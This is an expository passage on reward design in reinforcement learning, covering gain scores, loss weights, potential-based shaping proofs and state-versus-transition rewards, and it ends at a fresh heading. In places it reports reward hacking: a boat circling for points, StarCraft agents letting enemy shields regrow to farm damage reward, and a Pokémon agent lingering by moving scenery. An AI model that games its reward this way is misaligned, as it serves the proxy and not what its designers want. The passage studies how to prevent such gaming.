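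The boat again earned points for events, and it could keep earning them in a loop only because the targets came back. If targets stayed down once hit, each hit would leave one fewer standing for the rest of the race, so the boat could never return to its state before the hit, and its total points would be limited. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw the general lesson that a designer can't judge a reward function without its environment. They suspect that a different layout of targets, or a track without a lagoon, would have prevented the endless circling.

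Their collection also contains a first-hand account of a one-sided gain score. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark, a team of agents fights an enemy army in the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded the agents for reducing an enemy's hit points or shield points. But the units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regrow their shields. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, the agents passed up chances to destroy these units and instead let the shields recover, then shot them down again.

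In the terms of the floor example, Φ is minus the enemy's remaining points. The formula rewarded every rise in Φ but did not penalize the drops caused by regrowth. Unlike in the dirty-and-clean loop, the agents did not cause the loss themselves and only had to wait for it. A robot with a one-sided score could likewise keep scoring by cleaning up mud that people track in. Its owner could object only if the robot began to let more dirt in, for example by leaving doors open.

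### A loop the designer wants

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test based on CoastRunners. A boat moves around a ring-shaped track and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the researchers actually want, which is the net number of clockwise laps within 100 steps, with counter-clockwise motion counted as negative.

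Arrow tiles alternate with plain ones, so a boat that sails properly enters an arrow tile on every second step. A boat that moves back and forth between one arrow tile and the plain tile behind it does too, so it earns the same reward without completing any laps. Unlike in CoastRunners, where the loophole earned more, the two behaviours are rewarded equally here, so which one the agent learns depends on chance and on which is easier to learn.

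Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each of their environments. In the environments where the visible reward and hidden score differ, including the boat race, the agents became good at collecting the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm has any way to guess what a designer meant.

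One correct way to understand the fault is that the reward is not potential-shaped. But replacing it with changes in a potential Φ that depends only on the boat's position fails, because a full lap returns the boat to its starting tile and so earns zero, the same as standing still. The designer wants to reward one closed loop, the lap, but not another, the shuffle. Subtracting 3 points whenever the boat backs off an arrow tile achieves this. The shuffle then earns 3 − 3 = 0, while a clockwise lap keeps all its points.

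This repaired score is a difference of levels only if the state includes the number of laps completed. The boat then ends each lap in a new state, so a lap is no longer a closed loop. Whether a formula passes the closed-loop test can therefore depend on what the designer includes in the state.

### Charging more or less for losses

The one-sided score and the plain gain score are two members of a family. Let k be the weight on losses, so that a step earns

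(rise in Φ) − k × (fall in Φ).

With k at 0 this is the one-sided score, and with k at 1 it is the gain score. Over a whole run, the total is

Φ(last) − Φ(first) + (1 − k) × (sum of all falls).

In a closed loop, Φ rises by a total of x and falls by the same amount, so the agent's net reward is (1 − k)x. If k is below 1, the agent gains 1 − k for each unit of damage that it later repairs. If k is above 1, it loses reward for every setback, even one that it later repairs.

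| Behaviour | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty a clean tile, then clean it | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Lose 1 to gain 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 |

The last row matters when an agent must pass through a worse state to reach a better one. Suppose the robot must drive over a clean tile with muddy wheels to reach the only dirty one. It dirties the clean tile and then cleans both, which leaves one more clean tile than before. At k = 3 this earns −3 + 2 = −1, so the robot waits forever beside a tile it could have cleaned. In general, without discounting, the robot accepts a setback only if the later gain is more than k times the loss.

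With discounting, the penalty for new dirt, k, can be slightly below the cleaning bonus of 1 without creating a loop. Starting from a clean floor, the agent takes a penalty of k for dirtying a tile and gets a reward worth γ for cleaning it one step later, so it gains from the loop only if k is less than γ. A penalty of 0.95 is therefore safe when γ is 0.9, but creates a loop worth repeating when γ is 0.99. A designer who sets the bonus and penalty separately and is unsure of the balance may prefer to set k above 1, even though the agent will then avoid some useful setbacks.

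Unequal weights also appear in psychology. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people value outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, often their present situation, and that losses count for more than gains of the same size. In 1992 they estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains, so losing 1 to gain 2 scores −0.25.

Kahneman and Tversky's theory describes how people choose, not how they should, so it is no argument for setting k at 2.25. It also mostly concerns a single choice, with outcomes measured from one reference point, whereas the formula above moves the reference point at every step. This makes the timing of measurements important. If the robot's owner compared the floor only before and after the whole muddy manoeuvre, the formula would count a rise of 1 and no fall, and the robot would earn 1 even at k = 3. When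 k is 1, the frequency of measurement makes no difference.

Prospect theory's value curve also flattens, so a gain of 2 counts for less than two gains of 1. Such a curve can create loops even when gains and losses have equal weight. Reinforcement learning software often does something similar by clipping each reward to between −1 and 1. Suppose the robot could dirty all three tiles at once by tipping over a bucket. The clipped gain score would subtract 1 point for tipping the bucket and then add 1 point for each of the three tiles the robot cleaned, a net gain of 2 points per round. Only a score proportional to the change avoids every loop of this type.

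### Measurement error as income

So far the formula has used the true number of clean tiles. Suppose instead that it uses a sensor whose reading is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low at each step, independently of the other steps. The robot does nothing, and the floor doesn't change.

The change between two successive readings is then +2 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/4. Under the plain gain score, the expected reward is zero. The one-sided score counts the −2 as 0, so its expected reward is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 per step. An agent that idles for ten steps earns 5 points on average, more than the 3 points it would earn for cleaning the whole floor with a perfect sensor.

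Cleaning a tile still earns more than waiting here, but the margin shrinks to 0.75, with expected rewards of 1.25 for cleaning and 0.5 for waiting. The reward for waiting also grows with the sensor's error. If the readings were off by 2 in either direction, waiting would earn 1 point per step, so a robot that could smear its own sensor would have a reason to do it.

When the weight k is above 1, the robot loses reward by waiting instead of gaining it. It scores (1 − k)/2 per step, which is −1 at k = 3. This gives it a reason to avoid places where its sensor is unreliable, or to end the run early, whatever the condition of the floor.

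When gains and losses have equal weight, the intermediate readings cancel in the total, and so do their errors. Chen and colleagues show that the total for a run is off by the error in the last reading minus the error in the first. If each reading is off by at most 1, the total is off by at most 2, however long the run. A level score adds up the errors instead, so a sensor that always reads 1 too high puts the total off by 100 after 100 steps. But even when errors cancel in the total, one bad reading distorts the rewards on both sides of it, and both distortions affect a learning procedure that adjusts behaviour step by step.

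Random variation can trap an agent even without a closed loop. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who developed an agent that learned to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent whenever the screen differed enough from every stored screen, then stored the new one. The agent left the first room quickly but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new combinations. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

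His reward was a proper difference of levels, with Φ equal to the number of stored screens. That number never falls, so the reward left out no losses and the closed-loop condition held. The problem was that Φ rose when the flowers moved. His remedy would work less well for the floor-cleaning robot. With a rule that rewards only rises greater than 2, sensor noise would earn nothing, but the robot would be rewarded only one time in four that it actually cleaned a tile.

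## When does adding a progress score leave the objective unchanged?

In most of the examples so far, the progress score was the whole objective. Often, though, a designer already has a reward that expresses the task and wants a progress score only to help the agent learn. Suppose the floor robot earns 10 points for driving onto its charger once all three tiles are clean, and nothing for anything else. Docking ends the run. A robot that picks among its eight actions at random, as a learner roughly does at first, earns the 10 points in about 6 runs out of 100. With twenty tiles, it would earn them in fewer than one run in a million, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

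A score for each cleaned tile would give the learner some guidance much sooner. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the added score, but the designer still judges it by R alone. The addition is safe if the same policies are optimal for R + F as for R. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this always holds when

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

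Φ can be any function of the state, even a badly chosen one, and γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. This method is called *potential-based shaping*. The previous sums suggest why it works, since a term of this form adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every endless run, whatever the agent does. The proof also shows how the term affects the value of each action.

### The proof

Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. These numbers satisfy the *Bellman equation*,

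Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q(s', a')],

where E averages over the possible next states and "max" picks the best next action a'. In words, the best return after an action is the reward for that step plus the discounted best return from wherever the agent ends up.

Klassen sets out the argument in a few lines. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s') inside the brackets and subtract it again:

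Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

The last Φ(s') can go inside the "max" because it is the same for every action a'. Now write Q'(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q'(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + F(s, s') + γ max Q'(s', a')],

which is the Bellman equation for an agent with the reward R + F. With bounded rewards, bounded Φ and γ below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution. The best returns in the shaped task are therefore

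Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. For example, with γ at 0.9, docking when the floor is clean is worth 10, and waiting one step first is worth 9. If Φ is the number of clean tiles, and zero on the charger, both values fall by 3, to 7 and 6.

The same algebra works for any fixed policy, not just an optimal one. A policy that falls one point short of the optimum in the original task also falls one point short in the shaped task, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

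### Why γ has to be there

Suppose the designer sets Φ to four times the number of clean tiles, except on the charger, where Φ is zero. When all three tiles are clean, Φ is 12 before docking, so docking earns 10 + 0 − 12 = −2.

If the designer leaves out γ, each step of waiting on the clean floor earns 12 − 12 = 0. Docking earns −2, which is worse, so the robot waits forever. With γ, each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 12 − 12 = −1.2, which adds up to −12 over an endless run. Docking is then better by 10 points, as it was before the designer added the progress score.

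Without the γ, a sum of plain gains includes a level score of (1 − γ)Φ per step. On the clean floor, this is worth 1.2 points per step, or 12 points in total, which is more than the prize for finishing.

When γ equals 1, the two formulas are the same, so the plain gain score is safe to add. The theorem then also requires that every policy eventually ends the run.

### Could another formula be just as safe?

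Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a change to the reward is neither a potential difference nor a multiplication of the whole reward by a positive constant, it can make the agent learn a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to rule this out.

Adding the one-sided gain score to the docking prize can change the best policy, depending on whether the robot can dirty tiles and on the value of γ. If the robot has no way to dirty a tile, the best policy stays the same. If it can dirty tiles, it still does best to dock with γ at 0.9, but with γ at 0.99, repeatedly dirtying and cleaning tiles is worth more than the prize, so the robot never docks.

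A designer who knows the environment therefore has more freedom in choosing the score. Dirtying a tile is never part of an optimal policy for this robot, so subtracting a point for it doesn't change the optimal policies, even though the penalty is not a difference of potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

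Most designers know something about which states can follow which, but not everything. They may know that a robot can't jump across a room, but not where the walls are. The 1999 converse assumed no such knowledge. Jenner and colleagues show that ruling out some moves often doesn't make any other additions safe. Bounded potential differences are still the only additions that are safe in every environment the designer hasn't ruled out, as long as, wherever a state could lead to two different next states, there are different actions that might lead to them.

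### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues reach this result by treating states as points and transitions as arrows between them. The usual gradient of Φ on such a network gives each arrow the change in Φ along it, Φ(s') − Φ(s). They define a discounted version, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is the shaping term. The return of a run then corresponds to a line integral, a sum taken along a path.

This corrects the closed-loop test from the previous section, which ignored discounting. With discounting, a shaping term need not add up to zero around a loop. If Φ is the number of clean tiles and γ is 0.9, a robot that dirties a tile on a clean floor and cleans it again earns

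(0.9 × 2 − 3) + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3 − 2) = −0.57.

A robot that waits for two steps earns −0.3 − 0.27, which is also −0.57. Routes should be compared only if they have the same start, end and length, and the discounted totals of those routes have to match.

A loop can have a positive total without doing any harm. Let Φ be minus the number of dirty tiles, a natural choice. Waiting on a floor with three dirty tiles then earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 per step, or a discounted total of 3 points over an endless run. Every other endless run from that floor also collects 3 points from the shaping term, so the term gives the robot no reason to prefer waiting to cleaning.

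The curl test from the previous section compares only two-step routes, but that is enough in some environments. Jenner and colleagues prove this for environments where any two different steps from the same state can each be followed by one more step that brings the agent to a common state. The three-tile floor without its charger is one such environment.

### Good potentials and poor ones

The theorem holds for every Φ, so it doesn't help a designer choose one. But the proof suggests that an ideal choice is to set Φ(s) to the value of s under an optimal policy. In every state, the best action then has a shaped value of zero, and every worse action has a negative shaped value.

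For the robot with the docking prize, the optimal values are 10 with three clean tiles, 9 with two, 8.1 with one and 7.29 with none. If Φ is set to these values, a robot with two clean tiles earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for cleaning the third. Waiting earns −0.9, dirtying a tile earns −1.71, and docking too early earns −9. The robot can therefore choose correctly from the next reward alone. But anyone who knows these values has already solved the task, so in practice Φ has to be a guess at them.

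Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell tested such guesses. An agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, losing 1 point per step, with no discounting. Each move went the intended way with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. From most squares, an attempted move towards the goal therefore brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer on average, so a square at distance d is about d/0.8 steps from the goal. The researchers used Φ = −d/0.8. An attempted move towards the goal then raises Φ by about 1 on average, which offsets the point lost for the step, while an attempted move away loses about 2 points in all. They also tried half this potential, to see whether a cruder guess would work. Agents with either potential learned faster than agents with none.

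In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential was

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly and n is the number of the five subgoals completed. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. Each flag raises Φ by a fifth of t. Because the state records which flags the agent has, it can't collect the same flag twice. This potential also sped up learning, although it ignores where the agent is standing.

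According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a very poor guess at the potential can slow learning and waste the agent's exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why. Many learning procedures keep a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step, the procedure called Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just experienced:

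Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. Wiewiora compares two such learners. One receives the shaping term. The other doesn't, but every estimate in its table starts out higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two learners make exactly the same adjustments.

Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and Φ is the number of clean tiles. Both robots clean their second tile. The shaped robot's table starts at zero, and it receives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.4. The other robot's table starts at 1 for a floor with one clean tile and 2 for a floor with two. It receives no reward, and its estimate rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 2 − 1) = 1.4. Both estimates rise by 0.4, so they still differ by Φ(s), as they will after every later update.

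That difference is the same for all actions in a state. If the agent chooses by comparing actions, as nearly all common methods do, the two learners also behave identically. For a learner that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping therefore amounts to choosing the starting values, and Wiewiora recommends setting them directly.

If an agent's starting values are below the true values, the time it takes to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The time grows only polynomially if the starting values are high and the environment has no randomness, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried. A potential that ranks the states sensibly can therefore still slow the agent down if it is too low everywhere.

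### The potential has to be zero at the end

When a run ends after n steps, the shaping term leaves a remainder of γⁿΦ(sₙ). If that remainder depends on what the agent does, shaping can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) examines this problem. The standard remedy is to set Φ to zero in every state that ends a run.

A designer could easily make the mistake of giving the charger the highest potential because the robot should finish there. Here are the total returns for three policies from a dirty floor, with γ at 0.9 and Φ equal to the number of clean tiles until the robot docks.

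| Policy | Task reward only | Φ = 0 on charger | Φ = 40 on charger | Φ = −20 on charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock at once | 0 | 0 | 36 | −18 |
| Clean all three tiles, then dock | 7.29 | 7.29 | 33.53 | −5.83 |
| Never dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a potential of 40 on the charger, the robot does best to leave the floor dirty, because it loses the prize but reaches the 40 three steps sooner. With a potential of −20, it does best never to finish. Only a potential of zero reproduces the original returns, and the match is exact here because Φ is also zero in the starting state, where the floor is dirty.

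The zero potential at the end can look odd to a designer because it lowers the reward for the last step of a successful run. Docking on the clean floor earns 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 10. Subtracting those 3 points cancels what the robot earned from the potential on the way. Without this correction, the shaping term would be part of the objective. Some designers want it to be, so they keep the potential at the end.

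Time limits raise the same issue, because the remainder when time runs out is larger with three clean tiles than with two. The guarantee holds only if the remainder is the same whatever the agent did.

### Potentials that change, or depend on the action

A designer may want to improve Φ while the agent is still learning. Earlier proofs didn't allow this, because they assumed that the potential of a state never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to

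F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s),

where Φₜ is the potential in use when the agent is in s and Φₜ₊₁ is the one in use when it reaches s'. The sum cancels as before, provided the software subtracts the same number on leaving a state that it added on arrival. Suppose the designer doubles the potential while the robot is on a floor with two clean tiles. The robot received credit for a potential of 2 when it arrived, so leaving must cost it 2. If the software looks up the new potential and charges 4, the difference stays in the return. The guarantee also covers several agents learning together, in the sense that it preserves their Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

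Potentials can also depend on the action, which suits advice about what to do rather than which states are good, such as "dock when the floor is clean". With a potential Φ(s, a), the shaping term becomes γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), where a' is the agent's next action. But the shift in value is now Φ(s, a), which differs between actions and so can change which one the agent chooses.

On a clean floor, docking is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9. Suppose an adviser recommends docking by giving it a potential of 3 and waiting a potential of 0. The shaped values are 10 − 3 = 7 for docking and 9 − 0 = 9 for waiting, so a robot that follows the shaped values waits, against the adviser's recommendation. To choose correctly, it has to add each action's potential back before comparing them.

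### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Most people would find it easier to say "reward the agent for moving right or down" than to invent a potential. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed an automatic conversion. The adviser writes any reward A(s, a). While the agent learns its task, it also learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), using −A as the reward. Once these values have settled, they satisfy their own Bellman equation,

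Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')],

and rearranging it gives γE[Φ(s', a')] − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). On average, the shaping term equals the advice. The researchers also claimed that the agent doesn't have to add anything back when it chooses actions, as long as Φ starts at zero everywhere.

One test of the method used a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice that gave 1 point for each move right or down. An agent that received this advice as a plain extra reward got worse over time because it learned to circle and keep collecting points, like the cyclist. With the conversion, the agent learned faster than one without advice. The conversion also did best of five methods at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

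However, the two claims are hard to reconcile. If the shaping term ends up equal to the advice on average, the agent is in effect training on the task reward plus the advice, which is what trapped the other agent.

Five years later, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The agent's values shift by the *current* Φ(s, a), not its initial value. The initial value is the right correction only for the first action of the run, so setting it to zero doesn't remove the problem. The original experiments had used only helpful advice, which makes a change in the best policy easy to miss.

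Behboudian and colleagues tested the original method on a two-by-two grid, with an adviser who gave 1 point for each move *away* from the goal, the same reward as for reaching it. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. It did find that route when it added the current Φ back before choosing each action. But with a helpful adviser, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The researchers attribute this to Φ, which keeps falling as the agent learns about the advice. By the time the agent adds Φ back, Φ is more negative than the value used for shaping, so adding it discourages the actions the adviser recommended.

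Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the advice separately, uses it at first to help choose actions, and gradually reduces its influence to zero. In the small grid, this agent found the best route despite the bad adviser, and with good advice it learned faster than an unadvised agent in all three test tasks. The weakness is that the designer has to choose how quickly the influence fades. In the small grid, the researchers faded it over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, but a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance.

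### Bonuses for curiosity

Many agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which encourages them to explore. These bonuses usually aren't potential differences, so they can change the optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews three methods by Forbes and colleagues that try to preserve exploration without changing the optimal policy.

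Their first method, from 2024, defines a potential from the bonuses the agent expects to receive, and sets its final value so that the last step deducts the discounted total of the bonuses. A more general version from the same year lets the designer spread these deductions over the run. The deductions must fully cancel every bonus by the end, after discounting. With γ at 0.9, a 1-point bonus on step 2 requires a deduction of 1/0.9³ = 1.37 points if the deduction comes on step 5. No deduction may depend on what the agent does later. Both methods work only for runs that end, and the first also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the total expected bonus.

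In 2025, Forbes and colleagues introduced a method that drops these restrictions by using the learner's own estimates. If an action looks worse than the policy's average on the task reward alone, the method lowers its bonus until the action also looks worse in total. If the action looks at least as good as average, the method raises the bonus where necessary so that this also holds in total. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare, the method kept the benefit of the curiosity bonus, while earlier corrections did no better than exploring without one. Its guarantee is less direct, because it assumes that training settles on stable policies and the corrections depend on estimates that the agent is still learning.

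A weaker guarantee applies to a potential based on everything the agent has seen during training, such as a count of distinct places visited that never resets. Bahrpeyma reports a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues for potentials of this kind that only rise and have an upper limit. Eventually the remaining rises are too small to matter, and the agent's performance on the task gets arbitrarily close to the optimum. The guarantee does not cover how long this takes.

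### What still holds in deep learning

Modern agents rarely use a table. They estimate values with a neural network and often store past transitions in a *replay buffer* to train on repeatedly. The shaping theorem compares the optimal policies of two tasks, so for a fixed Φ it holds for any kind of learner. But as Bahrpeyma points out, it doesn't establish whether a network will find one of those policies.

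Wiewiora's equivalence is more fragile because it relies on changing one table entry without affecting the others. Adjusting a neural network for one state also changes its estimates for other states, so Bahrpeyma advises against assuming the equivalence for neural networks.

Changing potentials cause further trouble when the agent replays old transitions. If the software updates Φ(s') for a stored transition but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. Recomputing both with the current potential restores a valid shaping term, but only until the potential changes again. The network therefore keeps training towards a moving target, and no theorem in the review covers how well that works. A more basic difficulty arises if Φ comes from the agent's own value estimates, because Φ then depends on the learner as well as on the state of the environment. A guarantee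 would have to treat the learner as part of the state, and Bahrpeyma warns that this doesn't establish anything about the optimal policies of the original task.

Adding a constant c to the potential of every state in an endless task leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can affect how well an agent learns. The shift changes the reward on each step by (γ − 1)c, so with γ at 0.9, adding 10 lowers the reward by 1 point per step under every policy. Müller and Kudenko, whose 2025 experiments Bahrpeyma cites, found that such a shift measurably improved the effect of shaping in deep reinforcement learning. This would be unsurprising for a learner that stores its values in a table, because Wiewiora's result implies that the shift amounts to raising or lowering all the starting values at once.

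## Can a score on transitions be replaced by a score on states?

Many scores on transitions have an exact equivalent that depends only on states. Sometimes a designer can find it with a line of algebra, and sometimes only by adding a record of the past to the state. Without such a record, a score on transitions can express some aims that a score on states can't, and there are a few aims that neither can express.

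### Averaging over the outcomes

Averaging over the possible outcomes turns R(s, a, s') into R(s, a). If the robot's brush works 80% of the time, the averaged gain score gives 0.8 points for every attempt to clean a dirty tile, successful or not. No policy's value changes, because the Bellman equation uses only the average reward for each state and action.

Skalse and colleagues, who catalogued the changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies, call this one *S'-redistribution*. They prove that two reward functions give every action the same value under a policy exactly when these averages match. Even a formula that gives 0 points for a success and 4 for a failure has the same average of 0.8. Impossible transitions, such as a single attempt that cleans two tiles, can have any reward.

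The two scores match only for that brush. Once the brush wears down and cleans a tile on only 50% of attempts, the gain score gives 0.5 per attempt on average, while the flat score still gives 0.8. The robot now needs two attempts per tile on average, so the flat score gives it an average of 1.6 points per tile instead of 1. If the brush breaks completely, the robot can earn 0.8 points per step forever by scrubbing a tile that stays dirty.

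The difference can also change the best policy. If each attempt loses 0.6 points for electricity, the gain score nets 0.2 points per attempt with the new brush and −0.1 with the worn one, so cleaning is worthwhile only with the new brush. Under the flat reward, the robot keeps scrubbing even with the worn brush.

Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a formula equivalent to the correct one in the first can have any average in the second. For example, a formula that gives 8 points for a success and −28 for a failure averages 0.8 with the new brush and −10 with the worn one. This is a problem for anyone who infers a reward function from data in a simulator and then uses it on a real robot, because data that depend only on the values of actions in the simulator can't distinguish these formulas.

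Allowing only rewards of the form R(s, a) would rule out such formulas, but doing so assumes that the outcome of an action doesn't matter in itself. A better solution for the robot is to include the brush's condition in the state. The averaged score can then be 0.8 with a new brush and 0.5 with a worn one.

### Scores that split in two

To score states alone instead of transitions, the designer also has to remove the action and one of the two states from the score. The level score can replace the gain score over endless runs with γ below 1, because the two rank policies in the same order.

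The same method works for any score that adds one number for the old state to another for the new state:

F(s, s') = g(s) + h(s').

The agent collects h(s') on the way into s', whereas a state score would pay for s' one step later. The designer can make up for the delay by dividing by γ, which gives the state score

R(s) = g(s) + h(s)/γ.

Every endless run now has the same return as before, apart from the constant h(s₀)/γ. With g = −N and h = N, the score on states is again the level score times a constant.

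A quick check reveals many scores that don't split. Take a clean floor and a floor with one dirty tile. The robot could wait once on each floor, or it could dirty that tile on the clean floor and clean it on the other. Both pairs of steps start from the same two states and end in the same two states, so a score that splits must give both pairs the same total. The gain score does, since 0 + 0 = −1 + 1. The one-sided gain score gives 0 for the waiting pair and 1 for the other, and the fixed bonus gives 0 and 3, so neither splits.

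No state score matches either of those two scores on every run. This follows from Jenner and colleagues' converse. If the returns of two formulas differ only by a constant for each starting state, the formulas must differ by a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which always splits into a part that depends only on s' and a part that depends only on s.

### Giving the state a memory

A designer can still convert these scores by enlarging the state to consist of the previous state, the last action and the current state. A score on this enlarged state can equal R(s, a, s'). The score arrives one step late, so every return is multiplied by γ, which doesn't affect the ranking.

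This replacement increases the number of states. The three-tile floor has 8 states and 7 actions, so there are 56 ways to arrive at a state, plus the starting state. If the brush can miss, there are 12 more, because cleaning a dirty tile then has two possible outcomes. A floor of twenty tiles has about a million states and 41 actions, which makes 43 million combinations.

The memory needs to hold only what the formula uses. For the gain score on three tiles, it need only record whether the last step raised, lowered or left unchanged the number of clean tiles. Only 22 combinations of floor state and record can occur.

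Whatever computes the score needs this record, but the robot can choose well without it. Its future rewards depend on the current floor and on what it does next, so the previous step never changes the best action. This is no longer true if the formula depends on anything before the previous step. For example, if the owner rewards only the first five cleanings, the robot needs a count of how many it has done.

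Storing more past steps in the state soon becomes impractical. With seven actions, there are about 282 million possible sequences of ten actions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues give this growth as one reason to study rewards that depend only on the latest step. Someone writing down a task can usually enlarge the state easily, but Skalse and colleagues warn that people who infer rewards from recordings of an agent may not have the extra information.

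### Turning a utility into a reward

In the post *Utility versus reward function: partial equivalence*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compares a score for outcomes with a score for steps. His utility function assigns a number to a whole world, including everything the agent has done and observed. His reward function assigns a number to each step and may use the entire history up to that step.

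If the number of steps is limited, a reward function and a utility function can each replace the other. The utility is the sum of the rewards. To derive rewards from a utility, Armstrong picks any policy as a default and calculates the expected utility if the agent follows it from now on. The reward for a step is the change in that expected utility.

This is a gain score in which Φ is an expected utility. Its sum is the utility of the finished run minus a constant.

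Suppose the owner cares only whether the floor is clean after ten steps, with utility 1 if it is and 0 if not. If the default policy is to wait, the robot gains a point when it cleans the last tile and loses one if it spoils the clean floor. If the default is to clean any dirty tile, success is expected from the start, so the reward is zero unless the robot wastes so much time that it can no longer finish, at which point it loses a point. Starting with three dirty tiles, that happens on the eighth idle step. The two formulas give rewards at different times, but their totals always differ by exactly 1, so they rank all policies the same way.

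Runs that never end are harder to handle. Suppose the utility is 1 if the robot never dirties a tile and 0 otherwise. Armstrong gives a counterexample of this form in which the default policy eventually breaks the rule. The expected utility under that default is always zero, so every reward is zero and a careful robot gets no more reward than a careless one.

A default that never dirties a tile would fix this example, since the robot would then lose a point the first time it dirtied one. But discounting would shrink a late penalty to almost nothing, so the formula has to scale the penalty up to compensate. With γ at 0.9, the penalty for first dirtying a tile on step 50 must be about 194 points, and it grows without limit as that step gets later. Armstrong proves that every bounded, discounted reward corresponds to a bounded utility, while a bounded utility may need an unbounded reward or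 have no corresponding reward at all.

The conversions also assume that the agent calculates its expectations perfectly. Armstrong suggests that in practice a utility function is most useful when the designer knows which outcomes are ideal, and a reward function is most useful when the designer knows which local moves are best.

A comment on the post describes a bad change that leads to a better state, in which everyone is killed and replaced with happier people. A utility function that depends only on the final population would favour the replacement. A transition score could penalize the killing directly. A utility function could also penalize it by distinguishing a world that had always been happy from one that became happy through the killing and replacement. Armstrong's definition allows this because his worlds include a history.

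### Going round a ring

Suppose the robot patrols a ring-shaped corridor of six cells, moving one cell in either direction on each step. Its owner wants it to go clockwise. A clockwise lap and an anticlockwise lap both visit every cell once, so any score on position gives them the same total and cannot favour either direction in the long-run average. A score on transitions can favour clockwise laps by adding 1 point for each clockwise move and subtracting 1 for each anticlockwise move.

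Discounting makes the order of the visits matter, so a score on states can rank clockwise laps above anticlockwise ones, but this doesn't guarantee that clockwise laps score highest. Suppose the score gives 1 point for each step the robot spends in the cell just clockwise of the starting cell. With γ at 0.9, endless clockwise laps return 1.92 and anticlockwise laps 1.26, because the clockwise robot reaches that cell sooner. A robot that shuttles between that cell and the starting cell gets 4.74.

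No other score on position works either. If rewards depend only on position, the best move from any cell is to the neighbour with the higher value. With the cells numbered 1 to 6 clockwise, moving clockwise is a best move everywhere only if cell 3 is worth at least as much as cell 1, cell 5 at least as much as cell 3, and cell 1 at least as much as cell 5. These three values must therefore be equal, and so must those of cells 2, 4 and 6. Moving anticlockwise or back and forth is then just as good as moving clockwise.

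If the state also includes the previous cell, being in cell 3 after cell 2 is a different state from being in cell 3 after cell 4, so a score on states can reward one and penalize the other.

### Paying an agent when its reward function changes

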